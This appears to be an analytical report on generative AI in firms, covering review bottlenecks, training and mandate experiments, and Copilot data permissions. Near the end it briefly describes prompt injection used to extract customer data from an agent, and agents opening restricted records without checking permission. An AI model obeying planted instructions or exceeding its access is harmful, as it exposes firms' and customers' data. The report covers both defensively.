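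Releasing more software has not led people to use more of it. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share with fewer than 10 ratings rose from 79% to 86%. The new apps may be worse, or people may only have so much time to look for apps. In either case, a developer who produces twice as many apps has not doubled what customers get. These figures don't cover software that firms write for their own use or sell to other businesses, where customers may have asked for each feature and be waiting for it.

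### How far software stands for office work

Firms don't keep comparable records for sales proposals or budgets, such as when a manager started reading a draft, how many times it was sent back for changes, or whether the final version changed a decision. Researchers can therefore test for bottlenecks far more easily in software than in the work that most Copilot seats are for.

The mechanism should carry over to other office work, because many documents also need a second person to check or approve them, but the percentages probably don't. As Demirer and colleagues point out, software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI, so the first step speeds up less in most offices. Checking may also be harder there. A programmer can run automatic tests on new code, but a reader has to reason through a market report to find a wrong number. But plenty of office work has no formal review, and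 an employee who answers routine emails alone can send more replies by writing faster.

The Copilot trial gives mixed evidence. Meeting time didn't change, which limited the total gain, as the formula predicts. But people finished shared documents sooner, even though we would expect a review bottleneck to delay these most. An assistant may add to the work awaiting review, but it may also speed up review by summarising colleagues' comments.

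### Poor work passed to colleagues

A worker who saves time with AI can create more work for someone else. Suppose an employee saves 30 minutes by having an assistant write a memo, but the memo is so padded that 10 readers each need four extra minutes. The firm loses 10 minutes overall, but the writer sees only the time saved. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) show mathematically in *Delegation and Verification under AI* that a rational worker may hand too much to AI and check too little when the employer's standards don't match the worker's own incentives. In their model, small differences in how well people can check AI's work lead to very different behaviour.

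"Workslop" is a popular word for AI-written work that looks finished but is of little use. The term comes from a September 2025 survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers by BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab. According to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 40% had received workslop in the previous month, and 53% admitted to sending it at least sometimes. Respondents thought it made up 15.4% of the work they received, and each case took them an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes to deal with. BetterUp put the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, or about $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000 people.

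AI accounts for only a small part of the $9 million. AB magazine, an accountancy publication, quotes a BetterUp scientist as saying that each case took only about 20 minutes longer than if the sender hadn't used AI, which is about a sixth of the time spent on each case. On that basis, the extra cost is around $32 a month per affected employee, or $13 per employee across the whole organisation, and the yearly total falls to about $1.5 million. That would still cancel out a good part of the gain needed to cover a $30 seat.

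Even the smaller figure is unreliable. Recipients often can't tell whether a colleague used AI, and they may blame AI for bad work the colleague would have produced anyway. They also estimated the time from memory. BetterUp sells coaching to companies, so it benefits if employers believe their staff use AI badly.

Other surveys confirm that the complaint is common but don't measure the resulting losses. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (19%) described AI as moving work to the recipient. One resented getting documents labelled as AI-generated with a request to check them. The University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* cites a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, in which more than a quarter said AI had increased their workload, pressure and time on mundane tasks. Many also said AI had made them more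 efficient.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output of pull requests (proposed code changes) within a year. The data cover 802 programmers and 196,212 pull requests up to April 2026. After the announcement, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from their first human review to approval than others of similar size by the same programmer in the same month. They also drew about 9% more comments from colleagues.

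This suggests extra checking, but not clearly bad work. AI-written changes went through no more rounds of revision than others, and programmers didn't have to undo a larger share of their changes after they adopted AI. Chen and Stratton, who studied far more firms, did find more revisions. Neither study can detect a flaw that surfaces two years later, and the AI-written changes may simply have been more complicated.

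*AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) claims in its headline that mistakes are erasing any productivity gain. The article relies mainly on an argument by Karen Feigh, an engineering professor at Georgia Tech, that people know when they have finished writing something but not when they have finished checking it. This helps explain why review can take so long, but she doesn't measure how long checking takes, so her argument can't show that checking cancels out the gain.

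### Where the saved time goes

When a bottleneck keeps a team from finishing more, the most obvious use of the time people save is more of the same task. Chen and Stratton, in *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, classified about 17 million task descriptions from 500 firms. Before AI, 54% of an engineer's tasks were of the kind that coding assistants speed up. Adoption raised that share by one percentage point, so engineers did not make the shift towards planning or working with colleagues that enthusiasts had hoped for. The result covers assistants such as GitHub Copilot and Cursor, and agents may have changed the mix of tasks more.

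If the editor is already overloaded, using saved time to write more drafts only lengthens the queue, but using it to improve drafts can shorten it. An analyst who saves two hours and uses one of them to check figures may spare the editor half an hour, which is worth more to the firm than another unread draft. Jellyfish suggests that engineering teams put some of their saved time into testing, more careful reviews and tidying up old code, none of which would show up in a count of finished features. This is a reasonable guess, but it is also convenient for Jellyfish, whose customers want to know why their AI tools haven't produced more.

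Workers may also use the time they save to work shorter days. In the Copilot trial, people with seats spent slightly less time on email outside working hours. But at the company He and colleagues studied, the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%, and programmers were active on about one more day a month. The company had set a public target, which probably contributed more to the increase than the tool did. At another US technology company, Berkeley researchers found that employees with AI took on more tasks and worked faster, according to Scientific American.

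Finally, people may write more for others to read. An assistant makes a long email as quick to write as a short one, and the recipient may then need an assistant to summarise it. The Copilot trial found no sign of this, since people with seats opened fewer emails than before. But most of their colleagues had no seat, so the trial didn't test what happens when everyone in a firm has one.

### Moving the bottleneck

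A firm that sees drafts piling up can ease the bottleneck by training more editors, moving analysts into editing, or deciding that some reports don't need an editor. In Eastwood's article, Demirer advises firms to make teams smaller and put more people on late stages of the work, such as releasing and maintaining products.

Some software companies have already automated part of code review. At the best-documented one, which He and colleagues studied, pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only 50%, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

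| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review by an AI system | 19% | 84% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

The company met its target in the tenth month, when active programmers averaged 44 pull requests a month, up from 21. He and colleagues can attribute only about a 1.5-fold increase to individual programmers' use of AI. The rest of the increase came in early 2026, for everyone at once, and may or may not have come from AI. Spending on Claude Code reached $856 per programmer a month, or about $19 per pull request. That is cheap if the changes are valuable, but the study didn't measure their value. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. In projects begun before 2022, the gain from adopting AI was only 12% and could have been due to chance.

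Wang (2026), in *Code review bottlenecks*, gives a similar account of Assembled, the software company he co-founded. After its engineers adopted coding agents, the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to more than 16, while the number of changes that made it into the product increased only slightly. The company then built a system that approves low-risk changes automatically. Wang calls the early results very promising, but a founder's blog post is weak evidence of how well the system works.

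Hiring gives a broader picture of how firms adjust to AI assistants. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) studied 5,414 multinational firms that already stored their code on GitHub. Large firms review their GitHub contracts on a fixed schedule, and buying GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant, was easier during a review. The schedules were set before Copilot existed, so firms with early reviews can be compared fairly with firms whose reviews came later. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

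Among firms that adopted because of a review, hiring of technical staff fell by 29% a year later, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. The firms didn't lay off more people, and their total technical headcount didn't measurably change, because 16 fewer hires a quarter is few for a workforce averaging 8,000. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced ones held steady. The new recruits had about 1.3 more years of experience and were more likely to have an advanced degree.

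Firms therefore seem to want fewer people to write code and better-qualified people to review it, which is consistent with review being the bottleneck. But they hadn't increased their hiring of experienced people, so this is only partial evidence that they were trying to expand their capacity for review. They may mainly have been saving money on writing code, which AI had made faster. Employing fewer junior engineers now could also leave firms short of experienced reviewers in the next decade.

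Firms may also not know which parts of their work to redesign. In *Mapping AI into Production*, an experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups, researchers told some of the firms how others had reorganised their work around AI. Those firms found 44% more uses for it than the rest, mainly in product development and strategy. Information alone made a large difference, even among young companies with few old routines. Established firms have more routines to change, and their productivity may fall before it rises, a pattern known as the productivity J-curve, which McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found among US manufacturers using industrial AI.

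## Training and management

The experiment with 515 start-ups is also the best evidence that outside guidance can improve a firm's results. Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning ran it as a ten-week programme. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, every start-up got access to leading models, credit to spend on them and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied how other companies had rebuilt their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

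*Mapping AI into Production* reports that the firms that studied these cases completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Their demand for outside investment was 39.5% lower, and their demand for labour was the same.

The revenue gain was largest in the top tenth of firms, so a few very successful firms probably explain much of it. Suppose nine firms earn $1,000 each and one earns $11,000, an average of $2,000. If only the largest firm grows, to $29,000, the average rises to $3,800, or 1.9 times as much, although the other nine gained nothing. One start-up in the programme went from zero to $40,000 with four customers. The 12% rise in completed tasks is a better guide to what an established firm might gain, but even that may be too high, because a department head can't reorganise a whole company in a week as a founder can.

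In *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, Menkhoff (2025) tested a much lighter form of guidance on German firms. During a large business survey, randomly selected firms learned about productivity gains that researchers had measured, or about how many firms in their industry used AI. These firms then rated AI's potential more highly but were no more certain about it. A year later, they were more likely to have adopted AI if the survey respondent had a lot of influence over the firm's decisions, probably because respondents without that influence couldn't act on the information. The experiment doesn't show whether adopting AI benefited the firms.

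Firms that already used AI cut their prices when they learned how many competitors used it. Customers then get part of any productivity gain, so revenue per employee understates the gain.

### Training employees

Many employees get no AI training. In a November 2025 survey of US workers, 38% called AI training important and 15.9% said their employer offered it, according to Tech.co's *Only 15% of Workers Have Access to AI Training Tools*. The New York Fed describes the survey in Liberty Street Economics' *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace and the Value of Access* (2026).

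There is little experimental evidence that training helps. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) tested two ways to improve how people use an assistant they already have. The researchers work for Microsoft, and the participants were 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, all of whom had Copilot.

First, pairs of employees had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the company. Half the pairs could work however they liked. The other half had to meet on Teams, talk the plan through and ask Copilot to write a draft from the transcript. The pairs who had worked freely then took a standard course on Copilot's features, while the others learned to treat Copilot as a "thought partner", giving it context and going back and forth with it as they might with a clever intern. Finally, everyone worked alone on a response to three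 concerns about AI at Gap, including job losses.

| | Free use, then standard course | Required procedure, then "thought partner" course |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that handed in a plan | 93 of 97 | 71 of 97 |
| Average score for the plan, out of 22 | 15.6 | 10.7 |
| People who handed in a response | 123 of 194 | 87 of 194 |
| Average score for the response, out of 20 | 17.3 | 18.1 |
| Perfect scores, as a share of responses handed in | 62% | 77% |
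| Perfect scores, as a share of everyone in the group | 39% | 35% |

Pairs required to follow the procedure scored 5 points lower than pairs who worked freely (plausible range 3.2 to 6.7), and their odds of finishing a plan were about one-eighth as high. Part of the gap in scores comes from the grading, because the language model that marked the plans tended to give longer plans higher scores. Pairs who worked freely wrote 740 words on average, compared with 454 for those required to follow the procedure. Adjusting for length reduces the gap to 3.3 points.

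A bigger problem is that all the free pairs worked in the morning and all the others in the afternoon. Farach and colleagues point out that tiredness normally has an effect only about a third as large as this one, but something else could have gone wrong that afternoon. Of the 62 pairs whose experience is known, 23 never managed to meet online. They scored 12.3, almost the same as the 12.5 of the pairs who followed the procedure in full. We might expect this if some other problem had affected the whole session, though the 23 pairs may simply have lost time trying to connect. The result is therefore weak evidence that working jointly with AI does harm, but it is a good reason to pilot a compulsory procedure before imposing it.

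The evidence for the "thought partner" course is weaker than it first looks. Both groups had some training, so the experiment compared two courses, and the difference in average scores could easily be chance. Because 68% of responses got full marks, there was little room for improvement, so the researchers also compared the share of perfect scores, which was 77% for the course and 62% for the other group. They chose that comparison after seeing the scores, and it leaves out everyone who handed in nothing, including more than half of the people who took the course. When everyone is counted, the share who produced a perfect response was slightly lower among people who took the course. Some of those who handed in nothing had probably gone home after a frustrating first task, so the course isn't to blame for the lower share, but the experiment can't show that it helped.

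Skill in using AI seems to matter. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had 179 students at Texas A&M University spend three days learning how language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and others could use anything except a language model. The ChatGPT group did better on average in the exam that followed. The gains went mainly to students who had rated themselves good at questioning the model and checking its answers. Those who had rated themselves poor at this gained little or did worse, whatever their grades. Giving beginners a map of the topics to study made their results less uneven.

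Anand and Idan recommend that firms teach this skill in short courses, but they didn't test one. People's skill with AI may come from months of practice or a habit of doubting what they read, and a short course may not provide either.

Ordinary pilots usually combine the subscription with training, so they can't separate the effects of the two. At North Carolina's transport department, about 175 employees had to complete an online course before they got Copilot in 2025, and then had eight weeks of live sessions, tutorials and office hours (*Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption*, 2026). Nobody had Copilot without the course, so any benefit could have come from either.

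### Encouragement from employers

Surveys link workers' use of AI much more closely to encouragement from employers than to training. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed workers in the US and six European countries in 2025 and early 2026. In the later survey, 43% of US workers and 32% of European workers used generative AI for their job. Differences in the workers themselves, their occupations, industries and firm sizes accounted for 55% of the gap. Employers' encouragement to use AI accounted for 80% on its own, and for almost the whole gap when combined with the other factors. The 55% and 80% overlap, presumably because the jobs that are more common in the US are also ones where employers promote AI.

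Among workers whose employer offered no encouragement, tools or training, 10% used AI, compared with 21% of those who got only tools and 47% of those who got only encouragement. Training did not predict use once Bick and colleagues controlled for encouragement and tools. Workers at firms that reward good performance were more likely to use AI, but this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for all three kinds of support. Well-managed firms therefore seem to get more use by promoting and paying for AI, rather than by leaving ambitious employees to find it themselves.

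Encouragement alone is unlikely to raise use from 10% to 47%, though. Employers promote AI where it is useful, so encouraged workers often have jobs that suit it. Workers also report both the encouragement and their own use, and those who use AI every day are more likely to remember being encouraged. Sadun (2026), in *Discussion of Mind the Gap*, asks whether European employers hold back from promoting AI because they are poorly organised or because holding back suits their labour laws, regulations and workers' skills. If holding back suits them, urging them to promote AI would achieve little.

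The survey doesn't prove that training is useless either. A course may improve how well people use AI without changing whether they use it. Training may also increase use by making people feel that their employer approves of it, but a comparison that holds encouragement constant leaves out that effect.

Comparing firms that train with firms that don't can overstate the effect of training, because firms that are keen on AI may be more likely to offer it. Suppose 60% of staff at a keen firm would use AI without any training, compared with 20% at an indifferent firm. The keen firm runs a course and its use rises to 65%, while the indifferent firm offers no training. Use is then 45 percentage points higher at the firm that trains, although the course added only five. Longer courses would also seem more effective than shorter ones if the keenest firms run them.

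Bick and colleagues' figures also limit how much time encouragement could save. US workers estimate that AI saves them 2.3% of their hours, and Europeans estimate 1.4%. Closing that gap would save the average European another 22 minutes in a 40-hour week. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that employers' efforts were associated with higher use and smaller differences in use between groups of workers, but not with higher pay or shorter hours.

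Managers may also encourage staff to use AI by using it themselves, but this is hard to confirm. In the ChatGPT Enterprise records that Chatterji and colleagues studied, managers and executives sent fewer messages than junior staff. Job titles alone don't identify who works for whom, so these figures can't show whether people use AI more when their own manager does.

### What employees stand to gain

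An employee may have good reasons not to learn a tool that would benefit the firm. Suppose someone spends eight hours of their evenings getting good at Copilot, which then saves them 1.4 hours a week. If they can go home earlier, they recover the eight hours in about six weeks. If their manager fills the saved time with more work, they never recover those hours, while the firm gains from the first week. Most Danish users seem to be in the second situation, because they put saved time into other tasks and their pay didn't rise. A firm can reduce this problem by letting people learn during paid hours.

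Employees may also fear for their jobs, because showing that an assistant can do half of a job gives the employer a reason to cut that job. Sadun expects experts in particular to resist tools that make their expertise less valuable, and suggests involving them in deciding how to use AI.

The same fears give people a reason to hide their use. If an employee finishes a report in half the time and says nothing, they keep the time saved, but the firm can't give them more work and colleagues can't copy the method. No one knows how many people do this. Bick and colleagues mention use without the employer's knowledge as one possible reason why US workers reported far more AI use than firms did in the Census survey, but the narrow wording of that survey probably explains much of the difference. In Europe, where a survey asked firms about any business use, the share of workers using AI was on average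 only 4 percentage points above the share of firms. This makes the US gap weaker evidence of hidden use, but it doesn't show how common hidden use is, because employees can also hide their use at firms that officially have AI.

### Compulsory use

Some employers respond to reluctance by requiring a minimum level of use. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a Chinese medical-device company that built an assistant using DeepSeek's models and the company's own documents. In March 2025, the first month, only 14.8% of about 5,000 office, sales and technical staff tried it. The company then required everyone to make 200 queries a month and set a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of monthly pay, for repeatedly falling short.

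By the end of June, 59% had tried the assistant, but many were only meeting the quota. Of those who used it in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. Queries were concentrated in the last days of the month, and 31% were repeats or unrelated to work.

In July headquarters halved the target after staff complained. It announced the change in a vague memo, so some of the company's branches switched at once, others later, and 15 not at all that year. Gong and colleagues used these differences in timing to estimate the effect by difference-in-differences. The lower target cut queries by 29 per employee a month, of which 26 were repeated or off-task. The number of useful queries hardly changed, although on a usage dashboard this would have looked like a 30% fall in adoption.

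Monthly sales among more than 500 sales staff rose by 7% after the target fell, with a plausible range of about 1% to 14%. The sales figures cover only eight branches. Saved time can't explain much of the gain. If each pointless query took two minutes, 26 of them would take 52 minutes, or about half a percent of a month's work. The researchers suggest that staff may have been rushing to meet the quota on the busiest days for selling. Alternatively, the branches that acted quickly on the memo may have had more attentive managers, who were also doing other things to raise sales. Sales in the two sets of branches had moved together beforehand, which makes this less likely but doesn't exclude it.

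The better-supported result is that query counts are a poor target. When the target fell, managers cut their pointless queries by more than other staff did, so presumably they had been padding their figures too.

### Seats for everyone or for chosen roles

*Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) reports that a small share of employees account for most of the AI use within most firms. It draws on the New York Fed's surveys of businesses in its region, where more than 60% of service firms and about half of manufacturers now use AI. Buying a subscription for every employee might therefore look wasteful.

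A day of training can cost a firm more than a year of AI assistant seats at $30 a month. Suppose an active user saves six hours a month, worth $50 each, and half of that time becomes output. The firm gains $150 a month per active user, so buying seats for everyone breaks even if one employee in five is an active user. Adding a day of training, which costs $400 of each person's time, raises the first-year cost to $760 per person, compared with a gain of $1,800 per active user. The firm then breaks even only if 42% of staff become active users. A firm that doubts its staff will use AI therefore has more to lose by training everyone than by giving everyone a seat. Sadun probably puts too much weight on the fee in suggesting that seat prices deter small firms and that governments might subsidise them.

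Choosing in advance who should get a seat is also difficult. Customer-support experiments and ChatGPT Enterprise records both suggest choosing less experienced staff, but in the Copilot trial, colleagues with similar habits often used their seats very differently. Sadun argues that letting many people experiment is valuable because firms don't know beforehand which tasks AI will help with. If meetings and shared documents change only when most of a team has the tool, firms that scatter a few seats across departments will miss that benefit.

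A firm could give seats to whole teams, wait a few months and then reassign the unused ones. It would have to define "unused" carefully, because employees who know they will lose an unused seat can inflate their usage figures as easily as the Chinese staff did. With metered plans, the firm has to decide instead who may run expensive agents.

### How a firm can test its own rollout

Firms often hand out seats in stages, and choosing the first teams by lottery would turn the rollout into an experiment at little extra cost. In 2024 and 2025, a large technology company gave AI tools to randomly chosen sales and support employees for several quarters while others worked without them, according to the trial's registration, *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*.

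The lottery should pick whole teams, since people share drafts and tips with nearby colleagues. Before the lottery, the firm should choose its measure of output and collect several months of earlier records. Good measures track results late in the process, such as support cases that stay closed or the number of days until a client receives a finished report. The hours employees think they have saved and the number of queries they send are poor substitutes.

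The number of people needed is the earlier formula with an extra term for teams:

people in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ effect)² × (1 + (team size − 1) × r)

Here r is the share of the variation in output that lies between teams rather than within them. If output varies between people with a standard deviation of 30%, teams have 10 members and r is 0.1, then detecting a 5% gain takes about 1,070 people in each group. If past records predict half of the variation, about 540 in each group are enough, so a firm with 1,100 people in comparable jobs would have enough. A firm with 200 could reliably detect only gains of about 12% or more.

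To learn whether training is worth its cost, the firm needs to run a separate lottery among people who already have seats, with half taking the course now and half later. None of the studies above used such a lottery to measure the effect of training on ordinary work. A course probably has a smaller effect than the seat itself, so the test would need more people or a less variable measure.

The trial at Gap offers lessons for a firm running its own test of an AI assistant. The groups with and without access should work at the same times of day, and anyone who marks documents shouldn't know which group wrote them. Unfinished work has to count as missing output. The firm should measure the effect of access, including people who have it but never log in, and ask both groups which other AI tools they use. The test should run for at least several months, because use in the Copilot trial peaked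 just after people got access and then fell by about a third.

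## Access to data, permissions and links to work systems

Even keen, well-trained employees get little from an assistant that can't find the right file. A chat assistant with no link to the firm's records can polish an email to a client, but it can't check what the firm promised that client last year unless the employee finds the contract and uploads it. An integrated assistant searches the firm's records itself, so its value depends on which ones it can read.

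### How an assistant answers from company files

Suppose an analyst asks Copilot what discount the firm gave its largest client last year. According to technical documentation from Microsoft, Copilot then works roughly as follows:

1. It searches the firm's emails, chats and documents, but only those that this analyst already has permission to open.
2. It adds relevant passages to the analyst's question, a step Microsoft calls grounding.
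3. It sends the question and the passages to a language model.
4. The model writes an answer, which Copilot shows to the analyst with links to the sources.

Researchers call this method retrieval-augmented generation. The model receives the passages only while it answers, so it retains nothing permanent about the firm. Practical 365's *Deep Dive into Copilot for Microsoft 365* gives two reasons for not training a model on each customer's files instead. Training is expensive, and the trained model might not enforce permissions. If a model had been trained on the firm's salary list, it would be hard to make it answer the personnel director's questions about salaries and refuse everyone else's.

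The quality of an AI assistant's answer is limited by what its search finds. If the search misses the signed contract, the assistant may quote the discount from an early draft. Two colleagues can also get different answers to the same question because they have permission to open different files.

An assistant can retrieve restricted text if it checks permissions too late. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on securing such systems, describes a common design that retrieves passages first and checks permissions afterwards. In a test it cites, 86.1% of queries retrieved passages that the user had no right to see. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot reads only what the user may open, but a firm that builds its own assistant has to enforce that limit itself.

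### How correct permissions can expose a salary file

Suppose that in 2021 a personnel officer saved a spreadsheet of everyone's pay on an internal site. A manager couldn't open it, so the officer made a link that worked for all staff and then forgot about it. Nobody else opened the file for five years because nobody knew it was there. Now a colleague asks Copilot what senior analysts at the firm earn. Copilot checks that the colleague has permission to open the spreadsheet, then answers with names and figures.

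Every permission check in this example worked. The fault was oversharing, meaning that a file is open to more employees than intended. Blocking unauthorised searches wouldn't have helped, because the colleague was authorised. An ordinary search could also have found the spreadsheet, but an assistant can find it even when an employee only asks a casual question about pay.

Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, writes that when Copilot was announced, the permissions of Microsoft's customers were "an unmanaged jungle" and their security relied on obscurity. Public audits suggest that this is still true of some large organisations. TIGTA, the inspectorate that oversees the US tax agency, examined the agency's use of SharePoint, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing files, in *SharePoint Online Access and Security Controls Need Improvement* (2026). Of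 the agency's 18,353 sites, 52% had no logs before October 2024 showing who had received access and from whom. Another 47% had no record of how access was controlled.

On three sites that the auditors examined more closely, the agency couldn't justify access for 415 of 479 users. Seven of 20 sites held taxpayers' or other personal data that should not have been there, and one of the seven contained nearly 2,000 tax return files and 725 Social Security numbers.

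The auditors chose those sites by judgement rather than at random, so the proportions may not hold for the other sites. A missing justification also doesn't prove that someone shouldn't have access. An assistant that searched these sites could have shown tax records to anyone with access, though the audit wasn't about Copilot. Computer Weekly's *WA auditor general flags weak Microsoft 365 security controls across state entities* reports similar weaknesses at seven government agencies in Western Australia.

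An assistant can expose a file when controls fail, as well as through oversharing. *DLP for Copilot Customizes Data Access Messages*, a post on the Microsoft 365 for IT Pros blog for administrators, mentions a code error that let Copilot Chat expose confidential email.

### What it costs to hide files from an assistant

The table lists several ways firms can deal with oversharing, based on Microsoft's documentation and the rollout plan in Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Restricting Access is The Most Important Step* (2026).

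| Measure | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Review access | Site owners check who can open each site and remove people who don't need it | Staff time |
| Limit a site to one group | Only members of the group can open the site, even if others have a link | Anyone left out loses the files themselves |
| Label files | Copilot doesn't use the contents of files with certain labels | Authors have to label their files correctly |
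| Exclude a site | Copilot and company-wide search skip the site, but people can still open its files | Copilot misses the site's harmless files too |
| Delay the rollout | A few people get seats while administrators test the controls | Everyone else goes without |

Reviewing who has access to files deals with the cause of oversharing, but it can take a very long time. The US tax agency's tool for finding sensitive files didn't work with its new system, so administrators had to check files by hand. The average site held about 5,000 files, which would take 14 hours to check at ten seconds each. All 18,353 sites would take about 255,000 hours and cost $13 million at $50 an hour. Software can narrow the search, but someone who knows the files still has to decide who needs them. According to Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did*, even a single Copilot licence now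 comes with a tool that flags overshared and ownerless sites.

An administrator can exclude a site from Copilot by changing one setting, although the change can take more than a week to take effect if the site is very large. Petri therefore advises firms to exclude the riskiest sites first and repair the permissions afterwards. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros recommends that firms exclude any site they have doubts about.

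This caution makes the assistant less useful. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* warns that overusing exclusions leads to "inaccurate or incomplete results", because Copilot has less to draw on. Until July 2026, employees could still use Copilot to find files on an excluded site if they had opened them recently. Microsoft (2026) has since removed that exception and the Copilot buttons on excluded sites, though employees can still open the files themselves.

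The loss can be larger than the share of files hidden. Suppose an employee asks 20 questions a week about company files, and each good answer saves five minutes, for a total of 100 minutes. If the firm excludes sites that hold the answers to four of those questions, the employee loses 20 minutes of that saving. If they also spend five minutes on each bad answer before realising something is missing, they lose another 20. Hiding a fifth of the answers then cuts the time saved by 40%.

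A clear notice can reduce the second loss. Under Restricted SharePoint Search, an older and broader control, Copilot shows users a notice that an administrator has limited what it can search, according to Microsoft's *Announcing Restricted SharePoint Search*. The notice doesn't tell them which answers are incomplete. Microsoft will retire this control by the end of January 2027, so firms that rely on it have to replace it. In an update to *Restricted SharePoint Search Limits Copilot Results*, Berry (2024) notes that there is no migration path to the control's successor, the site-by-site exclusions.

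Hiding files can also improve answers. If a firm has six versions of its travel policy and five are out of date, Copilot may quote an outdated one. Microsoft says in a guide for administrators that overshared and outdated files can make results inaccurate. Excluding an old archive could therefore make Copilot safer and more accurate, but the sales team would find it much less useful without the current sales folder.

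The evidence on how much permissions affect output is weak, because none of the office trials varied how much Copilot could read. The argument that restrictions make Copilot less useful rests on Microsoft's warning, administrators' experience and the way the search works. The argument is convincing, but it doesn't show whether a typical firm loses 2% of the benefit or half of it.

### Reading files and acting in work systems

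Even an assistant that can read everything may save little time if employees have to do the work in another program. For example, if a customer asks for a refund, a read-only assistant can find the order and the refund policy and draft a reply, but the employee still has to open the payment system, enter the refund, get a manager's approval and close the case. Staff using Alibaba's customer-service assistant likewise still had to wait for sellers to approve refunds.

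Practical 365 describes how firms can connect Copilot's search to other systems, such as Salesforce customer records or a company database. This lets Copilot find a customer's order, but to issue a refund, an agent needs a connection that lets it change records.

The agent also needs permission to make those changes. The simplest option is to give it all the rights of the employee who started it. But a faulty agent might issue a hundred $10,000 refunds in a minute, a mistake that an employee with the same rights is unlikely to make. A firm may therefore prefer to give the agent narrower rights, such as refunds of up to $50 on orders from the past month.

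The firm then needs a record of what the agent did. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposed set of controls for companies' AI systems, lists what a firm should record each time an AI system retrieves information: the query, who or what made it, whether the system allowed it and why, and the source and version used. When an agent changes a record, the firm would also want to keep the old value so that it could undo a mistake.

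Firms also have to decide who is responsible for a wrong refund, the employee who started the agent or the manager who set its limits. If they don't, cautious employees will check every action themselves, creating the same kind of review bottleneck that slowed software teams.

Agents don't always respect limits that they have to work out for themselves. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests whether agents confirm that they are allowed to read a record before opening it, and finds that some do not. With a checklist, every model succeeded on at least 97% of the tasks that involved restricted records. That is encouraging, but there were only 12 such tasks, and a large firm's permissions are much messier. A firm is safer if its systems refuse requests for restricted records than if it relies on agents not to make them.

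Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in an email or document and the AI system follows them as if they came from its user. According to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, security researchers used this method to extract customer data from an agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the researchers expect others to emerge. If an agent can also make payments, the firm could lose money as well as data in such an attack.

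The best-measured deployment with links to work systems is the Chinese online shop software that raised small sellers' monthly sales by an estimated 51.6%. The study compared sellers with and without the whole package, so it can't separate the effect of the links to their shop data from that of the AI itself.

Suppliers are now building these links for offices. In November 2026 Spataro announced Copilot plug-ins for sales, customer service, finance and legal teams, and an expanded version of Agent 365, Microsoft's platform for agents. It is too early to know how these products affect a firm's output. According to an early account in Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, a simpler agent, the one in Outlook's calendar, failed to follow the guidelines it was given for making appointments. One writer's experience proves little, but the failure is discouraging. Microsoft makes both the agent and the calendar,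 so this is about the easiest work system to connect.

### Privacy law and works councils

Legal checks can delay a rollout even when the technology is ready. Under European data protection law, an organisation must assess the risks before using personal data in ways that are likely to put people at high risk. An assistant that searches everyone's emails can easily fall under this rule. In a list of lessons for the public sector, DataEthics.eu recommends such an assessment before deployment because Copilot can combine personal data in completely new ways. DataEthics.eu also says that managing Microsoft's products takes specialist staff, whom a small organisation may not have.

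Norway provides examples of the resulting delay. In November 2024, a year after Copilot's launch, the data protection authority Datatilsynet (2024) reported that many organisations were still undecided about it. Domstoladministrasjonen's *Innføring av Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat i Norges domstoler* describes a project with nine deliverables, set up to find out whether the country's courts could use the basic Copilot Chat safely, lawfully and to real benefit. The courts already had Copilot Chat in their Microsoft licence at no extra cost, so the price of a seat can't explain that delay.

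One thorough assessment can serve many organisations. In the Netherlands, SURF, which handles IT for universities and colleges, had specialists intercept Copilot's network traffic to see what data it sent. SURF has since lowered its rating of the privacy risks to medium, although PPC Land reports that some concerns remain. Assessments can go out of date. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros describes a plan by Microsoft to process some European requests in the US or Australia when its European data centres are full. A firm that had approved Copilot on the understanding that data stayed in Europe would have to reassess it.

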